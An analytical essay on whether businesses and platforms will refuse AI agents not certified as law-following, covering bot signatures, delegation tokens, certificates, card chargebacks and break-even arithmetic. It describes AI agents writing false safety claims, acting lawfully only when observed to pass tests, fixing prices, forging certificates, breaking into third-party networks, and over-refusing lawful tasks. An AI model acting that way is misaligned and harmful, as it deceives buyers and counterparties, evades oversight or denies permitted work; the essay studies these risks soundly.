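# Demand from businesses and platforms for AI agents certified to follow the law

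## The argument that counterparties will refuse agents that may break the law

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying goods, agreeing contracts or sending messages, without a human approving each one. Its owner (legal writers say "principal") is the person or organisation it acts for. A counterparty is whoever deals with the agent from the other side, such as a merchant, a bank, a marketplace, a website or the operator of another agent. Counterparties may come to demand some assurance that an agent will act lawfully before they deal with it. If that demand were strong enough, it could lead owners to choose law-abiding agents even where no statute required them to. Whether demand will be that strong is an open question, partly because proof of who an agent acts for, or of what it may spend, does not prove that it obeys the law.

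A firm that imports phone chargers and sells them through an online marketplace might have to choose between two agents to order stock, write listings, answer complaints and pay suppliers. Suppose a batch of 4,000 chargers fails a safety test, and the manager tells the agent to clear the stock by the end of June. The first agent would refuse to list the chargers as compliant. It would report the problem and suggest returning the batch to the factory, leaving the firm with the loss for the time being. The second would estimate the chance that anyone will find out, write listings with a false safety claim, and sell them all.

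A manager deciding alone might choose the agent that makes the sale, but an unlawful sale also affects other businesses. The marketplace will have to deal with the refunds and perhaps with a regulator, the bank that processes the firm's card payments will have to reverse some of them, and the factory may find its brand on a recalled product. Each of them could tell the firm in advance that it accepts listings, payments or orders only from an agent that has been independently tested for obedience to the law. The firm would then have to weigh what it earns from the unlawful sale against what it loses if all three refuse its business.

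### Law-following and unconstrained agents

The distinction between the two agents comes from *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues in the *Fordham Law Review*. The article starts with a loyal agent, which consistently acts for its owner's benefit according to the owner's instructions. If the owner's orders or interests point towards breaking the law, a law-following agent refuses. It refuses both unlawful orders and unlawful means of carrying out lawful ones, as Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) makes explicit. The charger case involves unlawful means, since clearing old stock is a legal thing to ask for. In a hypothetical case from *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a user lets an agent speed up the home internet connection, and a swarm of copies and helper agents ends up using a defence contractor's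 network without authorisation, although nobody ordered a crime.

An unconstrained agent, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", breaks the law when this serves its owner. Liability and bad publicity would hurt the owner, so a competent agent of this type avoids offences that others can easily detect and trace. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Because such an agent may obey the law whenever it is observed, a clean record gives a counterparty little evidence about which type of agent it is dealing with.

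Law-following is also a matter of degree. An earlier draft of the article, *Law-Following AI* (2025), explicitly does not require agents to obey every law perfectly. It gives priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and it would let an agent take some legal risk. A counterparty that asks for a law-following agent therefore has to specify which laws the agent must follow and how reliably.

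Real products fall between the two types. The draft notes that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, required compliance with applicable laws, and that Anthropic gave its Claude models a written "constitution" that steered them away from responses associated with illegal activity. The draft calls it "unclear" how well the deployed systems followed these documents. *AI Agents are not ready*, which measures AI agents against the legal duties of human agents, states that AI agents routinely fail both to follow lawful instructions and to refuse unlawful ones. The charger firm may therefore be choosing between an agent that usually refuses unlawful instructions and one that seldom does.

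### Why an owner may pay more for an unconstrained agent

The most obvious reason to use an agent that may break the law is that lawbreaking makes money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an unconstrained agent could also be a better accomplice than a human. It has no selfish reason to testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, its owner may be able to erase its memory, and it can work across borders using software that hides its identity. It might also hide the offence from its owner, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it.

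Deniability probably matters to more owners than help with serious crime does. The manager in the charger case never asked for a false safety claim. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the behavioural researchers Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, who observed in 2021 that people who delegate unethical work seldom order the unethical act itself, but instead name the result they want and choose not to look at how it is achieved.

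A law-following agent is slower even for an owner with no unlawful plans, because each legal check takes time. The draft of *Law-Following AI* concedes that an agent's efficiency would drop dramatically if it had to consult a human lawyer whenever a legal question came up. The draft answers that AI systems will soon be able to give good legal advice at machine speed, and the trend in exam results supports this. Lawfare reports that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. Exam grades don't show that a model will refuse an illegal order, but they do suggest that working out what the law requires is becoming easier for AI systems.

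Mistaken refusals are a separate problem, and better legal knowledge may not remove them. An over-cautious agent might decline to list kitchen knives or to send a customer a lawful reminder about an unpaid bill. Lawfare's proceedings describe such over-refusal as making an agent less useful without making it safer. They also warn that an agent that has learned the statistical link between men and violent crime might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman, exposing its operator to a discrimination claim.

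O'Keefe and colleagues write that, for an agent's owner, "every inherent law-following constraint is a tax on the principal's goals". They think most people would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously harmed someone for their benefit, but that many ordinary people would not mind if it cut a few legal corners. They therefore expect "a healthy demand" for unconstrained agents wherever these are sold, which would give developers less reason to build law-following ones. This argument is based on incentives, without survey or sales data, and how much more buyers would pay for an unconstrained agent is unknown. That premium would shrink if courts reliably held owners liable for what their agents do.

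### From a proposal for government to an argument about markets

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss refusal by government agents to deal with other agents. They suggest that the government could deploy agents that will not coordinate or transact with another agent unless it is verifiably law-following. The other agent might show this with an agent ID, a record that identifies an agent and carries information about it. The ID would attest that the agent had reached a minimum score on benchmarks (standard tests) of law-following.

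The suggestion is one of a few indirect ways to enforce a duty to use law-following agents. Another is a rule of contract law that would let a person cancel a disadvantageous contract if an unconstrained agent induced them to accept it. The authors also imagine AI chips that would run an agent only if a private or governmental body had certified it as law-following. They add that Congress could require the government to run its own agents only on such chips.

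A government could do these things, but the authors do not predict that shops, banks or marketplaces will do the same voluntarily. Their one prediction about the market is that there will be demand for unconstrained agents "in the absence of significant legal mechanisms". They say they are undecided about what the law should require of private owners before deployment, and they mention disclosure of an agent's law-following record as a milder option than approval by a regulator. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter piece for the legal site Lawfare, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) claim no strong opinion on how to regulate private owners' agents, and expect that police and civil suits can "likely provide a significant guardrail".

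A government that followed the proposal would still affect private business, because any supplier whose agent sells to a public purchasing agent would need one that passes the test. The effect of the contract rule is harder to judge. It gives owners a reason to choose law-following agents, since a contract is worth less to them if the other side can cancel it. But a counterparty who can cancel afterwards has less reason to check the agent beforehand.

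*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an argument about markets. It describes a certification system that could warn people and other agents away from an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as web browsers flag sites without HTTPS encryption. An agent that others refuse to deal with can do less harm, and if counterparties favour certified agents, developers might compete to meet higher standards. But a fraudulent shop can also use HTTPS, which only protects the connection. Similarly, the properties the paper proposes to certify include what data an agent collects, which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has, and an agent could meet a strict standard on each of them while writing false safety claims.

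Some counterparties already refuse AI agents, though not on the basis of whether the agents follow the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that counterparties, insurers and financiers may refuse to deal with an organisation that cannot settle who is legally answerable for its agents' acts, and notes that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. If a bank blocks every outside agent, an owner gains nothing at that bank by switching to a law-following one.

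Some participants at the workshop that Lawfare reported on thought existing markets and laws would constrain AI systems and the companies that deploy them, even without new regulation. Arbel and colleagues, however, argue that voluntary measures alone will not be enough, though counterparties may well refuse agents that cannot pay for the damage they do.

### The argument in five premises

The market argument concludes that owners will choose law-following agents because the parties they trade with will refuse the others. It needs five premises.

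1. Counterparties lose when an agent they deal with breaks the law. This is false if the harm lands mostly on strangers to the deal, or if the counterparty shares in the gains.
2. Counterparties can tell law-following agents from unconstrained ones before they deal. This is false if an unconstrained agent can pass the same tests or present the same credentials (digitally signed statements that the other side can check).
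3. Refusing agents without such assurance pays. This is false if the lost trade and the cost of checking exceed the losses avoided, or if a cheaper protection, such as a deposit from the owner, does the same work.
4. Owners need these counterparties. This is false if enough rival merchants, banks and marketplaces take any agent that comes, or if the owner can cheaply put a human employee in the agent's place.
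5. Owners cannot satisfy these counterparties while keeping an unconstrained agent for other work. This is false if one owner can run both agents and nothing that a counterparty sees connects them.

Most of these hold in degrees, and some invented figures for the charger firm show why that matters. Suppose the unconstrained agent is worth €200,000 a year more to the firm than the law-following one, after expected fines, and the firm's business with its marketplace, bank and supplier brings in €500,000 of profit. If all of that business depends on a law-following agent, the firm gives up €200,000 to keep €500,000, and the argument succeeds. If only 30 per cent depends on it, the firm risks €150,000 by staying with the unconstrained agent, which is less than it would give up by switching, so it stays. The firm gains from switching only if the share is above 40 per cent, so the argument doesn't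 need every counterparty to refuse, but it does need enough refusals to put that much profit at risk.

The firm could instead run both agents, sending the law-following one to every counterparty that checks and using the unconstrained one elsewhere. If €150,000 of the unlawful advantage comes from work that those counterparties never see, the firm keeps both its €500,000 and that €150,000, less the price of a second agent. The first four premises could therefore all be true without the owner giving up the unconstrained agent. The marketplace, bank and supplier would have partly protected themselves but done little for anyone else.

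Even their own protection may be incomplete. The manager could have the unconstrained agent forge a test certificate for the 4,000 chargers, then pass it to the law-following agent as genuine. The law-following agent would have no evident reason to refuse to list the chargers, and the false listings would appear under its credential. The fifth premise therefore looks like the weakest of the five. The second is nearly as weak, because an unconstrained agent would behave well under test whenever failing would lose its owner business. The premises also depend on one another. A cheap and accurate test would make it easier to tell agents apart, and it would make refusing the ones that fail more profitable because each check would cost less.

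### Card payments and disputed charges

Much of the discussion about checking agents concerns card payments, where detailed rules already determine who bears the loss when a transaction goes wrong. In a card payment, the buyer uses a card from a bank (the issuer), and the merchant accepts it through its own bank or processor (the acquirer). A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the issuer and acquirer and writes the rules that bind them.

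When a buyer pays €25 for a charger by card, the merchant sends the card details to the acquirer, the acquirer passes them through the network to the issuer, and the issuer approves or declines the payment within seconds. Later, the issuer pays the acquirer the €25 less a fee, the acquirer credits the merchant after taking its own fee, and the buyer settles with the issuer. Many marketplaces take the payment themselves, which puts them in the merchant's position, and pass the seller its share.

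Suppose the charger overheats and the buyer complains to the issuer that the goods were not as described. The issuer can return the €25 to the buyer and reverse the payment through the network, which is called a chargeback. The acquirer then takes the money back from the merchant, usually with a fee. The merchant may contest the claim with evidence, and if the two banks cannot agree, the network decides. If the merchant has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss. If a quarter of the firm's 4,000 buyers disputed the charge after it had closed, its acquirer would lose €25,000. An acquirer therefore has a direct interest in whether a merchant's agent describes goods truthfully in its listings.

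When a cardholder never authorised a payment, the issuer usually bears the loss if the purchase was made in a shop with a chip terminal, and the merchant usually bears it if the purchase was made online. If the issuer confirmed the buyer's identity during an online purchase, for instance through a prompt in the bank's app, the loss generally moves from the merchant to the issuer. Rules that move a loss onto the party that failed to adopt a required safeguard are called liability shifts, and card networks have used them to spread new security measures. Cardholders carry little of the risk; US federal law caps their liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50.

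An agent on the buyer's side strains these rules because its owner may deny having approved a purchase, and the payment networks' new agent programmes deal largely with proving that approval. An unconstrained agent could also exploit the dispute process for its owner's profit by repeatedly claiming that delivered goods had not arrived. This would quickly affect merchants and acquirers. Much other lawbreaking would hardly affect them, since a chargeback begins with a dispute over a particular payment. If the charger firm's agent misstates the value of a shipment to customs, or fixes prices with a rival's agent, no cardholder is likely to dispute a payment.

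## Identity, authority, recourse and lawfulness: four things a counterparty can check

Suppose the charger firm's agent sends a factory an order for 2,000 power adapters. Before accepting it, the factory may want to know which agent sent the order and who runs it (identity), whether the firm allowed the agent to spend that much (authority), who will cover the loss if the firm doesn't pay (recourse), and whether the agent would break the law to serve its owner (lawfulness). Each of these questions needs different evidence.

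| Assurance | Evidence that supports it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A signature that matches the operator's public key; a record that links the agent to a company or person | Whether the owner approved this act; whether the operator is honest |
| Authority | A signed mandate, which records the limits the owner has set | Whether the owner can pay; whether the permitted act is lawful |
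| Recourse | A solvent owner within reach of a court, an insurance policy or a deposit | Whether the agent will do harm; whether strangers to the deal can claim |
| Lawfulness | Test results or an audit from someone the counterparty trusts | How the agent behaves outside the tests; whether the tested version is the one now running |

"Know Your Agent" checks, named after banks' know-your-customer checks, cover an agent's identity, operator and authority. An agent is verified if it passes an identity check, and certified if a third party has tested or audited it and vouches that it follows a stated set of laws. Either kind of agent may present a credential with a valid digital signature, so a counterparty has to check what the credential covers as well as whether it is genuine.

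### How an agent signs a web request

Many bots identify themselves to websites by sending a name with each request, but any program can send the same name. Websites can also recognise a bot by its network address, but cloud companies own many of these addresses and rent them out, so an address may come with an earlier user's reputation.

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for identifying automated web traffic by digital signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies the protocol, which builds on an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

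A digital signature depends on a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one. If a software company hosts the charger firm's agent, the agent's visit to the factory's website goes as follows.

1. The software company creates the two keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its own web domain.
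2. Whenever the agent requests a page, its software signs the name of the factory's website and the address of the key file. The signature also covers the time of signing, an expiry time, a code that identifies the key, and the tag "web-bot-auth".
3. The agent sends the request together with the signature, a list of the items it covers and the address of the key file.
4. The factory's website checks the tag and the expiry time. The tag marks the purpose of the signature, which is to identify a bot.
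5. The website looks up the public key for that address, and downloads the key file if it has no recent copy.
6. It checks the signature with the public key. If the two match, the website applies whatever rule the factory has set for that address, such as admitting, slowing or blocking the agent.

If the website cannot download the key file, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as "unverified", separately from requests whose signature fails the check, because a technical fault at the operator's end is not evidence of fraud. The tag in step 4 does not show the agent's purpose, since an agent sent to buy adapters and one sent to copy the whole catalogue would both use it.

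The protocol lets the operator choose how much of a request a signature covers and how long it lasts. A signature that covers only the website's name is valid for any page and any order on that site until it expires, so anyone who sees the request in transit, such as a company that relays the traffic, could reuse it. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, and Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* instructions require one, preferably short. An operator can limit the signature to a particular page, but protecting the content of an order takes a further, optional step. Without that step, the signature on a request for 2,000 adapters does not protect the quantity.

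The operator also has no way to revoke a key. If a thief copies the private key, the operator can only delete the matching public key from its file, and each website will keep accepting the thief's signatures until its saved copy of the file expires. In Meunier and Major's example, a saved copy lasts a day.

Even when everything works, the factory learns only that someone who holds a key from a certain web address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that this does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can drop its address and set up a new one, and the protocol gives websites no way to share their opinions of an agent. The factory can, however, tell that it is dealing with the same party as last month. That helps honest operators who want websites to recognise them, the users Meunier and Major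 have in mind.

Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group for it in October 2025. The group's charter (IETF, *WG Action*, 2025) set April 2026 as the date for sending specifications to the IETF's steering group. The charter excludes authenticating end users, defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions and tracking bots' reputations.

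At a meeting that November, according to minutes from the IETF (2025), three participants objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem first. Another, Jonathan Hoyland, pointed out that anyone can post someone else's public key at their own address. Under the current text, a website has to match the key and the address as a pair, so trusting a key at one address does not mean trusting it at another. The working group adopted the text by Meunier and Major on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft and will expire in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

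Companies began using the method before then. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, a guide from a software vendor, OpenAI signs its agents' traffic, Amazon's service for running agents signs by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai verify signatures for the websites they serve. Lumar still describes the method as niche on the open web.

### How an owner passes authority to an agent

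A signature from the company that hosts the agent does not show that the charger firm agreed to buy any adapters. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a way for owners to prove such agreement. Visa's and Mastercard's agent programmes try to do something similar for card payments. Their method extends two protocols that websites already use, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service access to another, such as letting a calendar read airline bookings. OpenID Connect adds a login through a provider such as Google.

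The firm's manager logs in to the provider and registers the agent. Three digital records, called tokens, then link the person, the agent and the permission.

- The user's ID token identifies the manager. The provider signs it, as it does for an ordinary website login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It may also describe the agent's abilities, its limits and its relation to other systems.
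- The delegation token states what the agent may do on the manager's behalf. The manager signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, for example by a hash of each (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does).

These references prevent anyone from attaching the manager's permission to a different agent. When the agent presents its tokens, the factory checks the manager's signature, confirms with the provider that both identities are genuine, and compares the order with the limits in the delegation token. That token might allow orders of up to €10,000 from three named factories until 30 June.

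The delegation token should also include conditions on its validity, such as an expiry date or an address where counterparties can check whether the owner has revoked it. If the manager withdraws the mandate on 12 June, a factory that checks the address will refuse the agent's next order, while one that reads only the token could accept orders for another 18 days. An agent can save time by presenting its tokens without going through the full login procedure at each counterparty, but South and colleagues warn that the counterparty then has less assurance that the tokens are current. The full procedure reduces privacy, since the login provider can see which services an agent visits and build a profile of its owner.

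Writing the limits is harder than signing them. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, meaning the folders, accounts and tools the agent may use. They would start with resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce these even if an attacker has tricked the agent. The owner would describe the limits in plain language, a language model would turn them into formal rules, and the owner would approve the result. South and colleagues concede that the model may mistranslate the limits, that owners may approve rules without reading them properly, and that the counterparty sometimes has to enforce the limits itself.

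Limits on resources would do little to prevent the false safety claims in the charger case, because the agent needs the same marketplace account and listing tool to write a true description as to write a false one. The manager could instruct the agent to obey the law, but South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to enforce limits on their own. An owner who wanted an unconstrained agent could also leave the instruction out.

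Delegation becomes more complicated when one agent asks another for help. In an example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and passes on its owner's limits in plain English. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of those limits, for example read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions. The first agent or its owner then approves and logs this version. Web Bot Auth has no equivalent of this exchange. Meunier and Major describe a remote browser that adds its own signature to a request that an agent has already signed. The second signature shows that the browser forwarded the request, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

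Proof of authority can help settle who has to pay. Under the law of agency, which governs acting on someone else's behalf, an owner may have to honour a deal that the agent had no authority to make, if a reasonable outsider would have believed that it did. It is uncertain how courts will apply this rule to AI agents. South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its website's chatbot, and lost. They also mention a uniform law on electronic transactions, in force in 49 US states, under which a business that skips an agreed security check may have to bear the loss from an error that the check would have caught.

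With a signed mandate, the factory doesn't have to rely on the authority the agent appears to have, but the mandate could also weaken the factory's claim. If the factory reads a mandate for €10,000 and then accepts an order for €30,000, it can hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority for the other €20,000.

### Agent IDs, certificates and the means to pay

A valid key or token may lead only to a pseudonymous account. Chan and colleagues use "identity binding" to mean confirming a legal identity, such as a company's, and linking it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep that identity private and release it only to people with a right to it, much as internet providers can share customers' details in a criminal investigation. A customer with a burnt-out charger could then find out whom to sue without the charger firm having to publish a list of its agents.

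The same model can run as many instances, each with its own user, tools and memory, and two instances may behave differently. Chan and colleagues would therefore give each instance an agent ID. The ID would contain a unique identifier, cryptographically protected against imitation, and could also include the owner's identity, a description of the system and any certificates. It could link helper agents to the agent that created them.

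In the hypothetical home-network case from Arbel and colleagues, an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approves one of the network routes, and afterwards nobody claims the agent. "Thin" identity, their term for a link between an AI system's act and a responsible human, might have led investigators to an operator. They also want "thick" identity, which would distinguish AI agents as lasting actors with their own coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm. Web Bot Auth supplies neither by itself, because many agents may share one key address and the address need not lead to a named person.

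A certificate is a signed claim, or attestation, about an agent instance. The user, the company that deploys the agent or an outside auditor could make the claim. Current methods can't check some properties. For example, Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can usefully estimate whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. They also say that claims about future behaviour may go out of date as an agent operates, and they leave open how a counterparty can confirm that a certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with.

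Certifiers can also fail. TRUSTe, later TrustARC, sold privacy certification to websites. Chan and colleagues cite Connolly and colleagues, who found in 2014 that the company often made none of the checks it claimed to make, and Edelman, who found in 2009 that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. This is a case of adverse selection, in which the worst candidates have the most reason to apply. The same could happen with agents, since an owner who plans to break the law has much to gain from a certificate of good conduct. Preventing this would require testers to measure law-following well enough, which is a separate problem.

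An accurate certificate does not ensure that anyone can pay for a loss. The counterparty also needs an owner with enough money that a court can reach, or a substitute such as an insurer or a deposit. A fully identified owner may be bankrupt, or may live in a country whose courts will not help. An anonymous owner who has left €10,000 with an escrow agent (a third party who holds money until a deal is complete) offers protection up to that amount. That protection usually covers only the parties to the deal, so a deposit that secures the charger firm's orders from the factory would not compensate a customer whose charger catches fire.

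### Three agents that pass some of the checks

In the first case, the owner of a verified and authorised agent orders it to fix prices. The charger firm's manager tells the agent to agree a minimum price of €28 with a rival seller's agent, although both firms would otherwise charge €25. The agent signs its messages, its mandate allows it to set prices and write to other sellers, and the firm is solvent. The rival's agent can confirm all of this and has no reason to object, because the rival profits too.

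The loss falls on buyers, who each pay €3 more and probably never learn why. South and colleagues recommend that agents confirm each other's identity before working together, so that an impostor can't pose as a hospital and submit false insurance claims. Two firms in a cartel would also value this service, since neither wants to send its price plans to a stranger. The records might later help a prosecutor show that the firm had authorized its agent to negotiate prices. That could deter some owners, but it doesn't make the agent refuse the manager's order at the outset, as a law-following agent would.

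An anonymous agent may still follow the law. Suppose a shopper's agent compares charger prices and checks the chargers against recall notices, reading public pages without signing its requests. The agent breaks no law, but the websites have no evidence of identity, authority or recourse. The shopper may have good reason to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues note that losing anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Meunier and Major caution that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is a bot, a human or someone evading detection. A website that turned away every unsigned agent would exclude this one while still admitting the price-fixer.

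Websites might not need a name to manage such traffic. Eric Rescorla, who had pushed back at the November 2025 meeting, later co-wrote *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), which proposes a system that lets websites distinguish wanted from unwanted bots without tying a request to a particular sender. Certificates could work similarly. South and colleagues discuss a credential format that lets the holder disclose some claims and withhold others, so an agent might show a certificate of law-following while keeping its owner's name private.

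The remaining case is an agent that breaks into a third party's system even though its operator is reputable and easy to identify. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the previous month. An operator of that size can pass an identity check almost anywhere and pay for a good deal of damage, but neither prevents a break-in. A mandate helps only where some software or counterparty enforces it, and the victim of a break-in may never see one because the intruder bypasses the check.

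Such a victim is more likely to be compensated than the victim of an unknown attacker if it can trace the attack, which may be difficult because an intruder need not sign its requests. The agents' signatures would still be valid after a break-in, so other businesses that admit the agents because they trust the operator's name could not tell from the credentials that one had happened.

### Which assurances depend on the others

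Authority depends on identity, because the factory cannot confirm that the charger firm authorised an agent unless it can recognise both the firm and the agent. The delegation token therefore refers to the other two tokens. Often a counterparty can confirm identity but not authority, as when the factory recognises the agent but has no evidence that the firm wants any adapters. Recourse usually depends on identity too, unless an insurer or a deposit takes the owner's place.

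A counterparty checking that an agent is lawful must be able to recognise the agent, but does not need its owner's name. Otherwise, an unconstrained agent could present another agent's certificate. A lawful agent may still act without authority or leave the counterparty without recourse. For example, an agent that misreads an instruction and orders 20,000 adapters instead of 2,000 has probably broken no law, but it has exceeded its mandate, and the firm it acts for may be unable to pay.

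Arbel and colleagues give a reason to think the other assurances could still produce lawful conduct. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and every act on its behalf would need its digital certificate. It would combine identity, authority and some recourse. They expect it generally to obey the law, even if none of its agents cares about the law, because paying damages would use up resources the agents need for their own goals.

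That reasoning works best for offences that others are likely to detect and trace. Suppose a price-fixing agreement earns €20,000 and leads to a penalty of €100,000 one time in ten. The expected penalty is €10,000, so an agent that weighs only money would go ahead, even if it had passed checks on identity, authority and recourse. It would stop if the penalty rose above €200,000, or if the chance of detection rose above one in five. A law-following agent would refuse at any of these figures. Those three checks therefore don't show that an agent will follow the law, and a counterparty that wants a law-following agent also needs evidence of how it responds to unlawful orders.

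## When refusing an uncertified agent pays

A merchant has a commercial reason to refuse uncertified agents if unlawful ones cost it money (the first premise) and that cost exceeds the profit from the honest customers it would also turn away (the third premise). This depends largely on the kind of business, because a single unlawful agent could cost some businesses a lot of money and others very little.

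### What an unlawful agent can cost the other side

Payment fraud is the clearest loss a shop can avoid by refusing uncertified agents. Suppose an agent buys a power bank from an online shop in the United States, and after the parcel arrives, the agent's owner tells the card issuer that nobody approved the purchase. The shop can defeat the resulting chargeback only with evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment, which is hard to produce when an agent placed the order. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, merchants are therefore likely to let their existing fraud-scoring and bot-detection tools block agents.

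Merchants bear much of this loss on US debit cards. In 2023, they bore 49.9 per cent of fraud losses, up from 38.3 per cent in 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's report *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, which draws on a survey of larger card issuers. For payments without the physical card, such as online purchases, their share was 65.1 per cent.

Fraud statistics can miss false claims that goods never arrived, although the shop loses the goods just as it would if someone had paid with a stolen card. For example, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) counts a payment as fraudulent only if somebody made it without the cardholder's approval.

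Contracts that a court later sets aside also cause losses. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that under US law a contract is "voidable", meaning one side can cancel it, if that side agreed because of the other's fraudulent or material misrepresentation and was justified in relying on it. Because a material misrepresentation is enough, a court might not have to decide whether an AI agent can intend to deceive.

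Suppose the charger firm's agent tells a chain of hardware shops that the 4,000 failed chargers passed their safety test, and the chain pays €60,000 for them. When the chain learns the truth, it can cancel the sale, return the chargers and demand its money back. This reduces its loss but may still leave the chain with a good part of it. If the firm has already spent the money and has no other assets, the chain may recover very little. The chain will also have paid for transport and advertising, and it will have to find other chargers at short notice.

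Other businesses may depend on the same contract but have no right to cancel it. If the chain cancels, a marketplace may have to return its commission on the sale, and a lender that counted on the €60,000 may not recover its loan. Cancellation protects the chain but not these businesses, so they have more reason than the chain to ask beforehand what kind of agent the firm uses.

O'Keefe and colleagues also mention a stricter rule for government, under which Congress would make any official action by an AI agent void unless someone had shown before deployment that the agent was law-following. A void act never takes effect, unlike a voidable contract, which stands until the deceived side cancels it. A permit from an untested government agent would therefore be invalid, even if the agent had behaved perfectly. A counterparty would have to check the agent in advance or risk losing the benefit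 of an honest deal.

Data theft can cost a business more than any single order is worth. If a wholesaler gives a buyer's agent a login to its ordering system, the agent may copy the wholesaler's customer list or the prices it offers the buyer's rivals. The wholesaler would then have to investigate, close accounts and notify the people affected, some of whom may sue. If the agent also took card numbers, thieves may use them at hundreds of other shops, and those shops or their banks would bear those losses.

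Penalties for handling unlawful payments depend on the counterparty's legal duties. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and US sanctions law can penalise a company for a payment to a prohibited person even if the company didn't know that person was involved. A single agent that moves money for such a person could cost a payment company far more than it earns from thousands of ordinary customers. A shop that sells power banks has fewer such duties. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the law could make counterparties jointly liable if they fail to verify an agent's credentials, which would expose ordinary shops to a similar risk.

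### The share of unlawful agents a merchant will tolerate

Suppose the shop sells its power bank for $108, and the goods and delivery cost $100. An honest sale earns $8. If an unlawful agent's owner reverses the payment after delivery, the shop loses the $100 and pays a $20 chargeback fee, for a total loss of $120.

Let *g* be the margin on an honest sale, *L* the shop's loss on an unlawful one, and *q* the unlawful share of sales to uncertified agents. On average, a sale to an uncertified agent earns

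(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *L*.

This is positive as long as *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). With *g* = $8 and *L* = $120, the limit is 8/128, or 6.25 per cent. One unlawful sale cancels the profit from 15 lawful ones, so the shop breaks even if one sale in 16 is unlawful.

If 1,000 agents each come to buy one power bank and 20 of them (2 per cent) are unlawful, the 980 lawful agents bring in $7,840 and the 20 unlawful ones cost $2,400. The shop therefore accepts them all and keeps $5,440.

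Suppose a certifier then starts testing agents, and only honest ones can pass (real certificates will be less accurate). The shop will serve any agent with a certificate. When 500 honest agents have certificates, the uncertified group consists of 480 honest agents and the same 20 unlawful ones. The 480 still earn the shop $3,840, more than the $2,400 it loses to the unlawful ones, so it goes on serving everyone. At 680 certificates, the 300 remaining honest agents earn it exactly $2,400, and it breaks even on the uncertified group. Once more than 680 of the 980 honest agents have certificates, the shop does better by refusing every uncertified agent, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

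A smaller loss raises this tipping point considerably. If the shop asks each uncertified agent's owner for a $100 deposit, it loses only the $20 fee on an unlawful sale. The limit rises to 8/28, or 28.6 per cent. The 20 unlawful agents now cost the shop $400, which 50 honest agents can cover, so refusal pays only when more than 930 agents have certificates. If the loss *L* is zero, refusal never pays.

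Better screening also delays the point at which a shop gains by refusing uncertified agents. If fraud checks stop half of the unlawful sales before the parcel leaves, the other ten cost $1,200 at the original loss of $120 each, and the shop waits until more than 830 honest agents have certificates. Deposits and fraud checks therefore compete with certification. They may also be cheaper, since a shop can introduce either without anyone testing whether agents obey the law.

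The rule also assumes that a refused customer never comes back. If half of the refused honest owners get a certificate and return, refusal costs only half as much. Refusal then pays once fewer than 600 honest agents are uncertified, which happens after 380 certificates. A marketplace that sellers can't easily do without could therefore profit from refusing uncertified agents much sooner than a small shop whose customers have many alternatives.

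Unconstrained agents don't cheat every time, so a shop may profit from serving them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 agents are unconstrained, and each cheats the shop in one purchase out of ten. The shop still has 20 unlawful sales. If all 800 law-following agents obtain certificates, every uncertified agent is unconstrained, but only 10 per cent of sales to them will be unlawful. The shop earns $1,440 from their honest purchases. With *L* at $120, it loses $2,400 on the unlawful ones, so it refuses these agents. With *L* at $20, it loses only $400, so it will knowingly go on serving them.

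Past fraud rates suggest that many merchants are far from the point where refusing uncertified agents would pay. Gerdes and colleagues estimate that about 16 in every 10,000 US card payments made without the physical card in 2015 were fraudulent. If unlawful agents were equally rare, the 1,000 would include fewer than two, and the shop would not refuse uncertified agents until more than 97 per cent of the honest ones had certificates.

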